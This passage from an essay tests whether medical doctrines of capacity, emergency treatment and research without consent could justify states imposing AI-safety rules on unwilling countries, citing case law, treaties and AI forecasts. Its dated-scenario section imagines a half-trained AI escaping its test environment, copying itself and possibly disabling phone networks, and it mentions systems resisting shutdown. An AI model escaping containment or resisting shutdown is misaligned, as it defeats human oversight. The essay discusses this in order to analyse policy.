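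| Impaired judgment | Is too drunk to understand the risks | Has a ruler with advanced dementia and no one able to replace him | Act for them while the impairment lasts, within the doctrine's other limits |
| Disagreement | Understands the prognosis and doubts it | Has studied the evidence and thinks the danger small | Try to persuade, but treat the refusal as a decision |

### The case for calling denial an incapacity

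A defender of premise 3 can concede all this and rely on the third part of the test, the ability to use or weigh information. Starson could describe what his drugs were for. Similarly, a government might be able to recite every argument about AI catastrophe but be unable to let any of them affect what it does. If it would build superintelligence whether the chance of disaster were one percent or fifty, evidence about that chance plays no part in its decision.

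This could have three causes. Officials may fail to weigh the evidence because the harm has no precedent and the benefits are immediate. The AI industry may have captured the government by supplying its advisers, tax revenue and hopes of growth, so that anyone who warns of the danger loses influence. Or the government may fear a rival so much that it cannot consider stopping.

In *Re MB* (1997), an English case, a pregnant woman agreed to a caesarean section but could not bear the needle for the anaesthetic, and the Court of Appeal held that panic had temporarily taken away her capacity to decide. In *Re T* (1992), a young woman refused a blood transfusion after time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The same court held that doctors could treat her, partly because the mother's influence had overborne her will. Governments also experience plenty of fear and outside pressure, so the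 defender can argue that these undermined a country's decision without claiming that its officials are stupid or ill.

A cabinet that gives too much importance to next year's growth and too little to the risk of extinction has still weighed the two. It has made an unwise decision, which under the *Mental Capacity Act* is not enough to show incapacity. For that, the coalition would need evidence that the cabinet could not consider the danger at all, such as a standing order that nobody may put safety findings before ministers.

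Industry influence over a government is limited evidence that the government cannot decide for itself, because companies lobby almost every government about almost everything. The United States and China, which would run the proposed agreement, have the largest AI industries, so if lobbying removed capacity, they would be among the first to lose it. In *Re T* the judges examined one conversation and its effect on one exhausted patient. Comparable proof about a government would have to show that a company had in effect made the decision in place of ministers. Even then, the natural remedy is to seek a decision free of that influence from a parliament or court in the same country.

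Competitive pressure is the most serious of the three because it can trap even governments that weigh evidence well. Suppose a government believes there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe whoever builds superintelligence first. If it stops alone, its rival goes ahead and collects the benefits, and the chance of catastrophe barely falls. Each country may then do better by carrying on, even though both would prefer that neither did. A government in this position is still able to decide, but it needs a better option.

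The coalition can test whether fear of being overtaken explains a government's refusal by offering a halt that also binds its rival, with inspections. If the government accepts, it was able to decide all along, and the coalition no longer has to impose the rule. If it still refuses, that fear is a weaker explanation, although the government may reasonably doubt that inspections would catch cheating. A government that refused this offer would also differ from the woman in *Re MB*, who refused the needle but wanted the operation the doctors performed, because it would be refusing the halt itself.

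### A government that has read the evidence

Imagine a middle-sized country that plans a training run above the ceiling in the 2025 draft agreement. Its government appoints a panel of scientists, who hear from people who fear extinction and from their critics. The panel publishes a long report that puts the chance of the run leading to catastrophe at one in a thousand. The government rejects the ceiling, but it requires outside audits and promises to stop if the system tries to escape human control during testing.

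The government passes the first part of the test, understanding the relevant information, if the panel's report accurately explains how a system with the wrong aims might overpower people and what would follow if the panel were mistaken. If the report discussed only biased chatbots and lost jobs, the government would not have understood that information, and the coalition's first duty would be to explain the danger better.

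A state with archives and a civil service can easily retain information. An election might bring in ministers who have not read the report, but their officials can brief them.

The main dispute would be over whether the government used and weighed the information about the danger. The audits and the promise to stop are good evidence that the danger affected its decision, because the government accepted these burdens in response to it. The coalition could rebut this by showing that ministers had signed the contracts before the panel met and would have gone ahead whatever it found, or that someone had deleted an inconvenient chapter. Showing that the one-in-a-thousand estimate is far too low would not be enough.

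Communication is no obstacle, since the government can send its refusal by letter.

This government therefore has capacity, so premise 3 is false in its case. It may still be reckless. A one in a thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, and other countries never agreed to bear that risk. They can object that the government is endangering them, but that is a different ground for action from an inability to decide.

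Premise 3 could hold for a worse-run state. If one man makes every decision and has severe dementia or psychotic delusions, the medical test applies to him almost literally. Even then, a deputy or legislature may be able to decide, in which case Lord Goff's bar on officious intervention would require the coalition to leave the decision to them. A cabinet does not meet the test merely because it has not studied the evidence.

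### What the experts disagree about

The medical cases assume that doctors mostly agree on what is wrong with the patient. AI researchers agree much less about the danger. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, hold a view that an objecting government could adopt almost unchanged. They regard advanced AI as a transformative technology, but they expect that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than how fast the technology improves. They contrast this with what they call technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will overcome those limits. They want many defences against AI risks, of which alignment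 (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) is only one, and they think society's resilience is the most neglected. Someone who holds this view can take the technology very seriously and still think a worldwide halt is the wrong response.

Narayanan and Kapoor had argued at greater length in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, against treating AI as something like a separate species. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and that it works partly as marketing. A government persuaded by Bender would doubt whether a treaty on superintelligence had a definite subject. These are different objections, and Morris (2026), in *VET*, treats "AI Denial" and "AI Normalcy" as separate narratives. A coalition that called both objections denial would misdescribe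 many of the governments it was trying to persuade.

Even if the sceptics believe what they would like to be true, that is little evidence that they are unable to decide. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives such wishful thinking as the main reason for the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, and its author admits to sharing the wish, which may well be common. Practical Ethics' *Court rules that patients have a right to disbelieve doctors* (2024) discusses Thirumalesh, a patient whose hope of surviving shaped what she believed about her illness, and treats her belief as an expression of her autonomy rather than a threat to it. Motives can also distort the other side's judgment, since a country that leads in AI has something to gain from a rule that freezes everyone else's progress.

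A coalition should not conclude that a government is incapable of deciding because the government sides with some informed specialists against others. Only evidence about how the government reached its view could justify that conclusion. But the disagreement does not show that the danger is small, and a government that cited it as proof of safety would be plainly mistaken. Most experts could doubt that a catastrophe will happen even if its probability were far higher than anyone would accept for a bridge or an aircraft.

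The sceptics also support some safety measures. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and others from both camps agreed that alignment is unsolved. They supported transparency from developers, independent audits and preventing unmonitored recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without oversight. An objecting government that accepted these measures would agree with much of what its critics want. The dispute would then be over which rules to adopt, and it would be odd to treat the government as able to decide when it accepted the audits but not when it rejected the halt.

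### People who cannot speak

Some of those at risk from an AI catastrophe really are unable to consent or refuse, most clearly future generations. They cannot understand, weigh or communicate anything now, they have left no record of a refusal, and waiting would not let them take part before the decision. As with F in Lord Goff's case, a decision on their behalf would have to rest on their interests.

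The interests of future people probably favour caution, though not in every respect. People who will live in 2150 need humanity to survive until then, but they would also lose any cures that a long halt had prevented. Philosophers disagree about whether extinction harms the people it prevents from existing, since there may be nobody to be harmed.

The larger difficulty is that the coalition would impose the rule on living people, not future ones. It would close data centres in a country whose government has refused. An unconscious patient's presumed consent does not allow a doctor to take a kidney from the patient in the next bed, who has said no. The needs of future people may be a strong moral reason to restrict AI, but their inability to answer does not cancel anyone else's refusal. Both sides can also claim to speak for future people. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since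 2016, who can advise public bodies but cannot overrule the government, and no such office has worldwide authority.

Adults without a political voice, such as the subjects of a dictatorship or members of a minority with no vote, can understand the danger and form a view about it, so they have capacity even though they lack a way to make their view count. Their ruler's refusal may not express their will, but a foreign coalition that has not asked them has no better claim to speak for them. The *Mental Capacity Act* requires others to take all practicable steps to help a person decide before treating them as unable to. The equivalent here would be to find out what these people think.

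A country can also lack any government able to speak for it. Somalia had no functioning central government in December 1992, when the UN Security Council authorised a military force to protect the delivery of food. People were starving and there was no national authority to ask, so the intervention comes close to treating an unconscious patient. Such a country is unlikely to be building superintelligence, because a large training run needs reliable power and thousands of scarce chips. But someone might put a data centre there to avoid regulation, and the comparison would be most useful in that case.

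### The government as guardian

Young children cannot decide about AI, but they have parents and a government to decide for them. This suggests another version of the argument, in which the population is the patient and the government is a guardian refusing treatment on the population's behalf. The coalition would then have to show only that the government is failing the people in its care, not that it is incapable of deciding. The law also gives guardians less freedom to refuse treatment for others than it gives adults to refuse it for themselves.

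The classic American authority, *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), concerned child labour rather than medicine. Sarah Prince, a Jehovah's Witness, let her nine-year-old niece, who was in her care, offer religious magazines on the street in the evening. Massachusetts convicted her, and the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Justice Rutledge wrote that parents may be free to make martyrs of themselves, but not of their children before the children are old enough to choose.

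Courts have applied the same principle to blood transfusions. In *People ex rel. Wallace v. Labrenz* (1952), parents refused a blood transfusion for their newborn daughter on religious grounds, although her mother's antibodies were destroying her red blood cells. The girl received the transfusion after an Illinois court appointed a guardian who consented to it, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. An adult Jehovah's Witness with capacity may refuse the same transfusion, even if refusing it is fatal.

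A defender of imposing the rules can argue that a government risking extinction is making martyrs of its people's children. This is a better argument than calling the government incapable, because it explains why a guardian can be overruled even when intelligent, sincere and fully informed, as the parents in these cases may well be.

The guardian analogy fits a country's children much better than it fits the rest of the population. Most of the people whom a government represents are adults with capacity, and in a democracy they chose it and can remove it. A coalition that treats the government as their guardian has to treat them as wards. States have done this before, when the Covenant of the League of Nations placed former German and Ottoman territories under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations" because their peoples were supposedly "not yet able to stand by themselves". The UN Charter later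 barred trusteeship over any territory that had become a member state, and in 1960 the General Assembly declared that a lack of political or educational preparation should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. A coalition that described an unwilling country as a child would revive an idea that most of the world has formally rejected.

The transfusion cases also depend on a kind of evidence that doesn't exist for AI rules. The doctors in *Labrenz* had a clear diagnosis and a treatment that usually worked. Courts are more hesitant when the treatment is dangerous or likely to fail. In *Newmark v. Williams* (1991), the parents of a three-year-old with an aggressive cancer refused chemotherapy because they were Christian Scientists. The boy would die without it, but the doctors gave it only about a 40 percent chance of success, and it was painful and could have killed him. The Delaware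 Supreme Court refused to override the parents. Nobody knows the success rate of a worldwide halt on AI, and an air strike or a broad embargo could hurt the children it was meant to save. Export controls on the most powerful chips would be easier to defend by the courts' reasoning, because they do much less damage if the danger has been misjudged.

### Who could play the court's part?

When parents refuse a transfusion, the hospital normally asks a judge, who has no stake in the result and hears both sides. There is no equivalent judge with the necessary powers over states. If the draft agreement's Executive Council ruled on a third country's refusal, it would be ruling on its own request, as if the hospital decided whether to override the parents.

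The International Court of Justice is more independent, but it can decide disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. UN bodies can ask it for an advisory opinion without the objecting state's agreement. The opinion would not be binding, but it could show whether judges outside the coalition found the legal case convincing.

The UN Security Council can bind a country that objects. It may order sanctions or authorise force once it finds a threat to the peace, and UN members accepted this power when they joined. But its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can each veto such measures, so the Council could act against a small country's data centre but not against one of theirs. Its members also vote according to their interests, and it does not have to hear evidence as a judge would.

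In 2005, world leaders accepted a form of guardianship called the "responsibility to protect". They agreed that every state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If a state manifestly fails to do so, others may act collectively through the Security Council. A government does not commit any of these crimes merely by taking part in a risky technology race. Extending the list to AI catastrophe would need a new agreement, and the states most likely to object would have to be asked too.

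States could create an expert tribunal, with judges from countries that do not lead in AI. It would have to hear the objecting government and decide whether its refusal was a real decision. If the tribunal found that the government lacked capacity, it would still have to ask whether the proposed rule served that country's own people, and whether a chip embargo would protect them as well as an air strike would. The New Law Journal's *Court of Appeal rules on clinical decisions & mental capacity* (2026) reports a ruling that sets a similar requirement for doctors, who need a best-interests analysis for every treatment decision about an adult who lacks capacity.

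## Is there too little time to ask, and what may be done meanwhile?

A coalition that found a country unable to decide for itself would still have to show that it could not wait for an answer. Premise 4 of the argument is that waiting would carry a serious risk of AI catastrophe and that imposing the rule now would reduce that risk. Advocates of a halt tend to defend this premise by describing how bad the catastrophe would be. Under the emergency doctrine, it also matters how soon the harm would become unavoidable and how long asking would take.

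A surgeon who finds a slow-growing tumour during another operation usually has time to let the patient wake up and decide, even if the tumour is certain to kill the patient within ten years. The surgeon may repair a torn artery without asking because it can kill the patient in minutes, although death is equally grave in both cases.

### Precaution or rescue?

Geisinger's example of a precaution that did not count as an emergency is *Rogers v. Lumbermens Mutual Casualty Company*, decided by the Louisiana Court of Appeal in 1960. In March 1958 Dolly Rogers went into hospital to have her appendix removed. She had one daughter and had been seeing doctors because she could not conceive another child. While she was under anaesthetic, her surgeon, Keith Mason, also removed her womb, ovaries and fallopian tubes. The defence argued that he had found something unexpected and that her health required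 the operation. But Mason testified that there had been no emergency, and that he had removed the organs as a precaution and because he thought it good surgical practice.

The judges accepted his good faith and did not criticise his medical judgment, but they held him and his partner liable and awarded Rogers $3,500. Her husband had been on the floor below throughout the operation, and nobody had asked him. The hospital's records included a form, signed by Rogers, that authorised treatment "found necessary to perform this operation". The judges thought it almost worthless because it did not identify the operation.

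A coalition would have the same problem if it relied on a country's signature on a vague declaration. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, 28 countries and the European Union recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, but signing it did not mean they agreed to let others close their data centres.

Louisiana has kept two requirements separate: that treatment is urgent, and that there is no chance to ask for consent. It did so in *Karl J. Pizzalotto, MD, Ltd. v. Wilson*, a 1983 decision that cites *Rogers*, and in the Legislature's rule for patients who arrive from another health facility unable to consent.

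Mason's operation was a precaution because nothing would have got worse before Rogers woke up. An intervention that cannot wait is a rescue, even if harm is unlikely. A paramedic who puts a neck brace on an unconscious crash victim knows that the spine is probably intact, but acts at once because one wrong movement could paralyse the patient. By this standard, interrupting a training run that might slip out of control tonight is a rescue, even if the run would probably have stayed under control. Most of the 2025 draft agreement is precaution. Its ceiling on training runs, its ban on some research and its register of chip clusters would apply indefinitely, whether or not anyone was about to build something dangerous. These may be wise, but governments normally adopt such policies through laws and treaties.

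A defender can reply that the size of the harm makes even a short delay dangerous. Suppose the chance of passing the point of no return is 6 percent a year, spread evenly over the year. Waiting sixty days for an answer then carries a risk of about 1 percent. With eight billion lives at stake, that amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

This is a serious argument, but the toll of asking is 80 million only if the imposed rule would remove the whole risk during those sixty days. If it would remove half, the toll is 40 million, and the coalition has to compare that with the deaths its own enforcement might cause. An air strike on a nuclear-armed country could carry a comparable risk. Doctors also accept some danger in order to ask. Heart muscle dies every minute an artery stays blocked, but they still ask a conscious patient before opening it.

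### What the forecasts measure

No forecast gives a date for an AI catastrophe. The best-known ones cover earlier steps, and their dates differ by about two decades, partly because they cover different events.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, saw a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*). He expected full AGI, which would match exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. In November 2026, Digg reported his current estimate as a 65 percent chance of minimal AGI before 2028 (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*).

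The Forecasting Research Institute used a much higher threshold in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It polled experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team examined the company's internal data for eleven weeks.

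Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, rely heavily on METR's estimate. They forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI systems and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI.

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | The chance of AI that can do most people's ordinary cognitive tasks | About 65 percent before 2028 |
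| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | The date of AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it comes this century | Median expert 2050, median superforecaster 2047 |
| METR, November 2026 | How fast one company's models are improving on well-defined tasks | About twice the earlier pace |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | The date of AI that could replace a company's human researchers, without a deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |

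METR's figure is less firm than it appears in the table. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

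Whether this measurement implies an early date depends on whether faster research produces better models that speed up research further. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the current speed-up. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power, so if AI has doubled overall progress through software alone, software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Improving software takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, the speed-up in research labour must be the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. If better models then speed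 up research further, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

There is some reason to doubt the panel's distant dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A median date of 2047 also leaves a substantial chance of a much earlier date.

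A coalition therefore has good reason to prepare for very capable AI within a year or two. To show that it has no time to ask, it would need evidence that something irreversible is likely to happen in a particular country before that country can answer. None of these sources provides such evidence. The earliest median date from any of Lifland and colleagues' models is February 2027, and a coalition that began asking in early December 2026 would still have about two months before then.

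### How long it takes to ask a country

Two months would not be enough to negotiate an ordinary treaty. Formal arms control negotiations have often lasted years, though some environmental agreements have been reached much faster.

| Treaty | Talks began | Text agreed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | July 1963 | October 1963 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | September 1992 | April 1997 |
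| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | July 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| UN Framework Convention on Climate Change | February 1991 | May 1992 | March 1994 |

The fast cases had advantages that a halt on AI would lack. The notification convention followed the Chernobyl disaster and mainly committed governments to share information. The Montreal Protocol built on a framework that countries had adopted in 1985, and it limited a fairly small group of chemicals. A worldwide halt would require intrusive inspections and cost its members far more, so the arms control treaties are a better guide to timing. A treaty that took as long as those did would come much too late if Lifland and colleagues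 are right about 2027, although there would be time for several if the panel's median dates are right.

Asking one government to pause one training run, and getting an answer, can take much less time than negotiating a treaty. Treaties take years because many governments must agree on the wording and each wants something in return. In October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba six days after Kennedy announced their discovery, even though some of the letters between the two leaders took hours to arrive.

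If a government refuses within a week, the coalition had time to ask, even if it has no time left to change the government's mind. The coalition therefore cannot rely on the emergency doctrine, just as a doctor cannot when a patient refuses at once.

### An example with dates

In a hypothetical case, the coalition learns on 1 March 2027 that a country outside its agreement plans a very large training run, from 1 September to 1 December. The coalition's experts fear that the finished system could resist any attempt to shut it down, so they treat 1 December as the point of no return. Cutting the data centre's outside connections would contain the system and take six hours, so the coalition can wait until 30 November to act. On 2 March it sends the government its evidence and requests a reply by 1 May. That leaves seven months after the reply deadline for argument, inspection and a better offer,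 so there is clearly time to ask.

Suppose the coalition prefers an embargo on chips and spare parts, which would take nine months to slow the run. To take effect by 1 December, the embargo would have to start on 1 March, the day the coalition hears of the plan. The country is no more dangerous than before, and the coalition is short of time only because it has chosen a slow measure. That choice should not give it emergency powers, and it may not need them to stop selling its own chips.

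Suppose that the country starts the run as planned, and at six in the morning on 10 November engineers at the site report that the half-trained system has escaped from its test environment and is copying itself to other computers. Experts think it must be contained within 36 hours, by six in the evening on 11 November. Cutting the connections takes six hours, so the coalition must start by noon that day. That leaves 30 hours to telephone the president, the deputy, the leaders of parliament and the country's embassies. If one of them has authority and agrees, the coalition has actual consent. If nobody answers, perhaps because the system has disabled the telephone network, the comparison with an unconscious patient becomes close. At noon the coalition may then cut the connections, but it may not bomb the site, because the milder measure would be enough.

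Experts would rarely agree on a single figure such as 36 hours. If their estimates ran from 12 to 60, a careful coalition would plan for the low end, and the words "apparently necessary" in the Restatement would protect a doctor who did the same. Even 12 hours would give the coalition time to telephone many governments and ask for their consent.

### Acting before the danger is visible

A defender can object that the example makes the danger too easy to see. An escape may go unreported, and the last safe moment to act may pass months earlier, inside a company, while everything looks normal.

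Recent evidence supports this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), another METR study, reports that AI's ability to do AI research is becoming harder to measure. Forecasters were also surprised. Lifland and colleagues now infer an acceleration that even their most aggressive model, less than three months before their November update, gave a chance of under 4 percent of being so large.

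Doctors who suspect sepsis give antibiotics before the laboratory has identified the bacteria, because the result can take days and the patient may die first. By the same reasoning, a coalition that waits for proof that an AI system is dangerous may get it too late for any measure to work.

A doctor who suspects sepsis may act on incomplete evidence, but still asks a patient who can speak. Similarly, a coalition that believes in December 2026 that the last safe moment to act could fall in 2027 can write to every government that month. If it lets the months pass and then pleads urgency, it is like a doctor who has time to ask but chooses not to, and the emergency exception does not cover that doctor.

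The defender may answer that asking is dangerous, because a government that learns of the coalition's fears could hurry the run or hide it. This is probably the best practical reason for not asking. But it is also a reason to believe that the government would refuse, so a defender who uses it to support premise 4 has to give up premise 5. The case for acting secretly then has to rest on something other than presumed consent, such as the international law of necessity, which has its own imminence requirement.

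It is also unclear when to start acting against an invisible danger, since someone could have made the same argument in 2020 and could make it again in 2035. A coalition can reduce this problem by publishing in advance what evidence would count as an emergency. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold of this kind. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI plausibly explains the difference. Cotra thought the company had already met the threshold, and Anthropic said in an amended securities filing in November 2026 that it had, based on what it expected from future models.

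The strongest public evidence of urgency therefore comes from a company in the United States, the country that would help lead the coalition under the 2025 draft. If that evidence justifies emergency measures, the natural place to begin is an American data centre, where the American government can act under its own laws without another country's consent.

### Treating the patient while a court decides

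Urgency sometimes allows a doctor to treat a patient who appears to have refused. Under English law, adults who have capacity can make an "advance decision" to refuse a specified treatment if they later become unable to decide. If the decision is valid and applicable, it binds doctors as if the patient were refusing now. To refuse life-sustaining treatment, the patient must put the decision in writing, sign it before a witness and state that it applies even if life is at risk.

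Doctors may still be unsure about the document, since the patient may have withdrawn it or later done something clearly inconsistent with it. The Court of Protection can then declare whether an advance decision exists, is valid and covers the treatment. Under section 26(5) of the *Mental Capacity Act*, while someone is seeking the court's ruling, an apparent refusal does not stop anyone from giving life-sustaining treatment or doing anything they reasonably believe necessary to prevent a serious deterioration in the patient's condition.

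The rule is sensible because a court can end unwanted treatment but cannot revive a patient who has died. But a hospital may also rely on it to keep treating without ever asking the court. *Advance Decisions* (Ruck Keene, 2026) describes several cases in which delay did harm. In *Re AB* (2025), a hospital trust accepted that it should have applied to the court about a patient's advance decision and had not. Mr Justice Poole held that giving a treatment against a valid and applicable refusal is as unlawful as treating a capable patient who says no. He added that section 26(5) "is not a reason to delay seeking a decision from the court."

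In an earlier case, *A Local Authority v E* (2012), doctors had seen an ethical predicament since at least 2009. E was too ill to take part by the time the case reached a judge, but an earlier application might have let her speak for herself. In a third case, a hospital trust gave Brenda Grant artificial nutrition and hydration for 22 months against her advance decision, and later paid her family £45,000.

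Doctors cannot use section 26(5) merely because they think a refusal is foolish. They must be unsure whether the refusal exists, is valid or applies. Poole held that anyone who questions the authenticity of an apparently valid document must give reasonable grounds, and Ruck Keene suggests that doubts are genuine only if staff have taken steps to investigate them. The section also applies only to patients who can no longer decide for themselves.

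A coalition could apply the medical rule on doubtful refusals to a country whose government rejected an AI safety rule and then collapsed, or one where two rival cabinets sent contradictory replies. The medical rule would not cover a functioning government that confirms its refusal by telephone, because that refusal is not in doubt.

### Research on patients who cannot consent

Section 26(5) covers treatments whose effects doctors understand, such as ventilators. Nobody has tried a worldwide halt on AI, so it is more like an unproven treatment. American law allows researchers to test unproven treatments on emergency patients without their consent, but under a stricter rule than section 26(5). The US Food and Drug Administration's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996), which announced the rule, calls it a "narrow exception". A typical use would be a trial of a new drug for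 cardiac arrest, where the patient is unconscious and has minutes to live.

The rule is section 50.24 of title 21 of the federal regulations, and eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* gives the current text. An institutional review board, a committee that vets research on human subjects, must approve the trial in advance, and a doctor who is not otherwise taking part must concur. The board has to find that:

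- the patients' lives are in danger, and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory;
- the patients cannot consent, the treatment cannot wait for a representative's consent, and researchers have no reasonable way to identify likely patients beforehand;
- the treatment may directly benefit the patients themselves, animal and other early studies support this, and the risks are reasonable;
- the researchers could not practicably carry out the trial without the exception.

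Researchers must also define the "therapeutic window", the period in which the treatment could work, and commit to trying to reach a representative within it. If no representative is available, they must try, where feasible, to give a family member the chance to object. Before the trial begins, they consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and from which the patients will come, and publish its plans, risks and expected benefits. An independent committee monitors the data during the trial, and the researchers publish the results afterwards. They must tell patients, or those who speak for them, about the trial as soon as feasible, and either may end the patient's participation at any time without penalty.

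An imposed halt would fail one of these conditions because a coalition can ask every member state of the United Nations for consent in advance. Researchers cannot ask next year's cardiac arrest patients because nobody knows who they will be. The 193 member states are already known, and only a small number of them could host a dangerous training run in the near future.

The treatment must also offer a benefit to the patients researchers test it on, so a coalition could not impose a rule on one country mainly to protect others. It would need evidence that the rule would make that country's people safer, even after accounting for the damage from enforcement.

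### A fourteen-day pause

Together, these two rules would support a short interruption of one dangerous training run while a tribunal considers the case. Both would need adapting, since no existing court has this job, and fourteen days is an illustrative limit. The measure might work as follows:

- The coalition may start only if it has specific evidence that a particular system is likely to become uncontrollable before anyone with authority in the country can answer.
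- It must first apply to an independent expert tribunal. A duty judge can rule within hours, and the coalition has to prove the emergency.
- The pause stops the run and cuts its outside connections. It leaves the chips, the data and the half-trained model intact, so that the country can resume the run later.
- Scientists from outside the coalition monitor the pause and can end it early if it is doing more harm than expected.
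- The pause lapses after fourteen days, and only the tribunal can extend it.
- It ends at once if a government able to decide rejects it.

A pause of this kind would be expensive but reversible. If a run used 100,000 chips that each rented for $2 an hour, pausing it for two weeks would cost about $67 million. An air strike could not qualify as a temporary measure, because it would destroy the chips and might kill the people who maintain them. The permanent ceiling in the 2025 draft could not qualify either.

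The pause would be simple to carry out if the country were renting chips in a coalition member's territory, since the owner could switch them off. If the data centre were in the country itself, the coalition would probably need a cyberattack, which can spread. The Stuxnet worm, built to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment and discovered in 2010, infected tens of thousands of computers elsewhere. Just as the research rule requires animal studies first, the coalition would have to test its method beforehand, preferably on its own members' data centres.

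During the emergency, the coalition would have to keep trying to reach the government, and then any deputy, legislature or diplomat with authority to answer. It should also speak to the engineers at the site, who know what a sudden stop might break. Most of the consultation would have to happen much earlier, with the coalition explaining the plan to each country that could host such a run. It would hear from each country's parliament, its scientists and those the plan could harm, such as hospitals whose records sit in the same data centre. This would be hardest in a dictatorship, where few people can safely speak for anyone but the ruler. The American rule on emergency research requires consultation but does not put the research to a vote.

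These early talks could also produce actual consent. Each country could state in advance whether it would accept a fourteen-day pause and whom the coalition should call. Governments have agreed to a pause before they had a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, soon after their talks on a test ban began. The pause lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing.

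Some countries would say in advance that they reject any pause, and others would reject it when the coalition called. The American rule lets a patient leave a trial without penalty, so a coalition that relied on that rule could not impose sanctions on countries that refused.

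## What follows when the refusal is already known?

Premise 5 of the argument is that other states have no reason to believe that a country would refuse the rule if it were able to decide. A doctor can easily meet this condition with a stranger in an ambulance, but not after learning that the patient has said no. A known refusal is an objection, made now or earlier, that the person who wants to act knows about. Several governments have publicly objected to international AI rules or institutions, though not all to the same thing. Three medical cases help show which of these objections matter.

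### Catherine Shine's refusal

Catherine Shine, the patient in *Shine v. Vega*, was 29 and had been asthmatic for most of her life. She was a doctor's daughter and knew her illness well. Her attacks came on and passed quickly, and she had never needed a breathing tube. On the morning of 18 March 1990, she had a severe attack at her sister Anna's apartment. She agreed to go to Massachusetts General Hospital on condition that she receive only oxygen, and someone at the hospital assured Anna that Catherine would.

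The staff gave her a mask that delivered oxygen and medication. She complained that it gave her a headache, took it off and indicated that she wanted to leave. A blood test at about 7.15 showed that she was very sick. Jose Vega, the only attending physician in the emergency room, concluded that she needed a tube in her windpipe. She resisted, and he agreed to try the oxygen mask first. Anna called their father in England, who told one of the doctors that Catherine was well informed about her asthma and urged him to seek her consent to any treatment.

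By about 7.40 Catherine was breathing and talking more easily. When the doctors left the sisters alone, Catherine told Anna to "run". A physician and a security guard caught them at the exit, and Vega ordered staff to strap Catherine down by all four limbs. At about 8.00 a second blood test showed that she had improved somewhat. Vega had not read the result and testified that it would not have changed his decision. The staff began inserting the tube at about 8.25, some 45 minutes after strapping her down. Vega never discussed the risks and benefits of intubation with her. The hospital released her the next day.

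Her family testified that she had nightmares, could not work for several months and swore never to go to a hospital again. In July 1992 she had another severe attack at home but did not want to go to hospital. Her brother called an ambulance after she lost consciousness, and she died despite two days of treatment. Her father alleged that the forced treatment had left her with an intense fear of hospitals, and that her delay in seeking help was a substantial factor in her death. Experts for the defence testified that her treatment could not have caused post-traumatic stress disorder, and that she would probably have died in 1990 if she had received only oxygen. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court did not decide what caused her death.

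The trial judge had told the jury that patients have no right to refuse treatment in a life-threatening emergency, and the jury found for Vega and the hospital. The higher court held that this instruction was wrong and ordered a new trial, where a jury would have to decide whether Catherine had been capable of consenting. Vega regarded her combativeness and her attempt to flee as signs of confusion, but the judges called the evidence that she was capable "compelling". They accepted that doctors may consider a patient's refusal of life-saving treatment when assessing capacity, but held that the refusal does not by itself determine whether the patient is capable.

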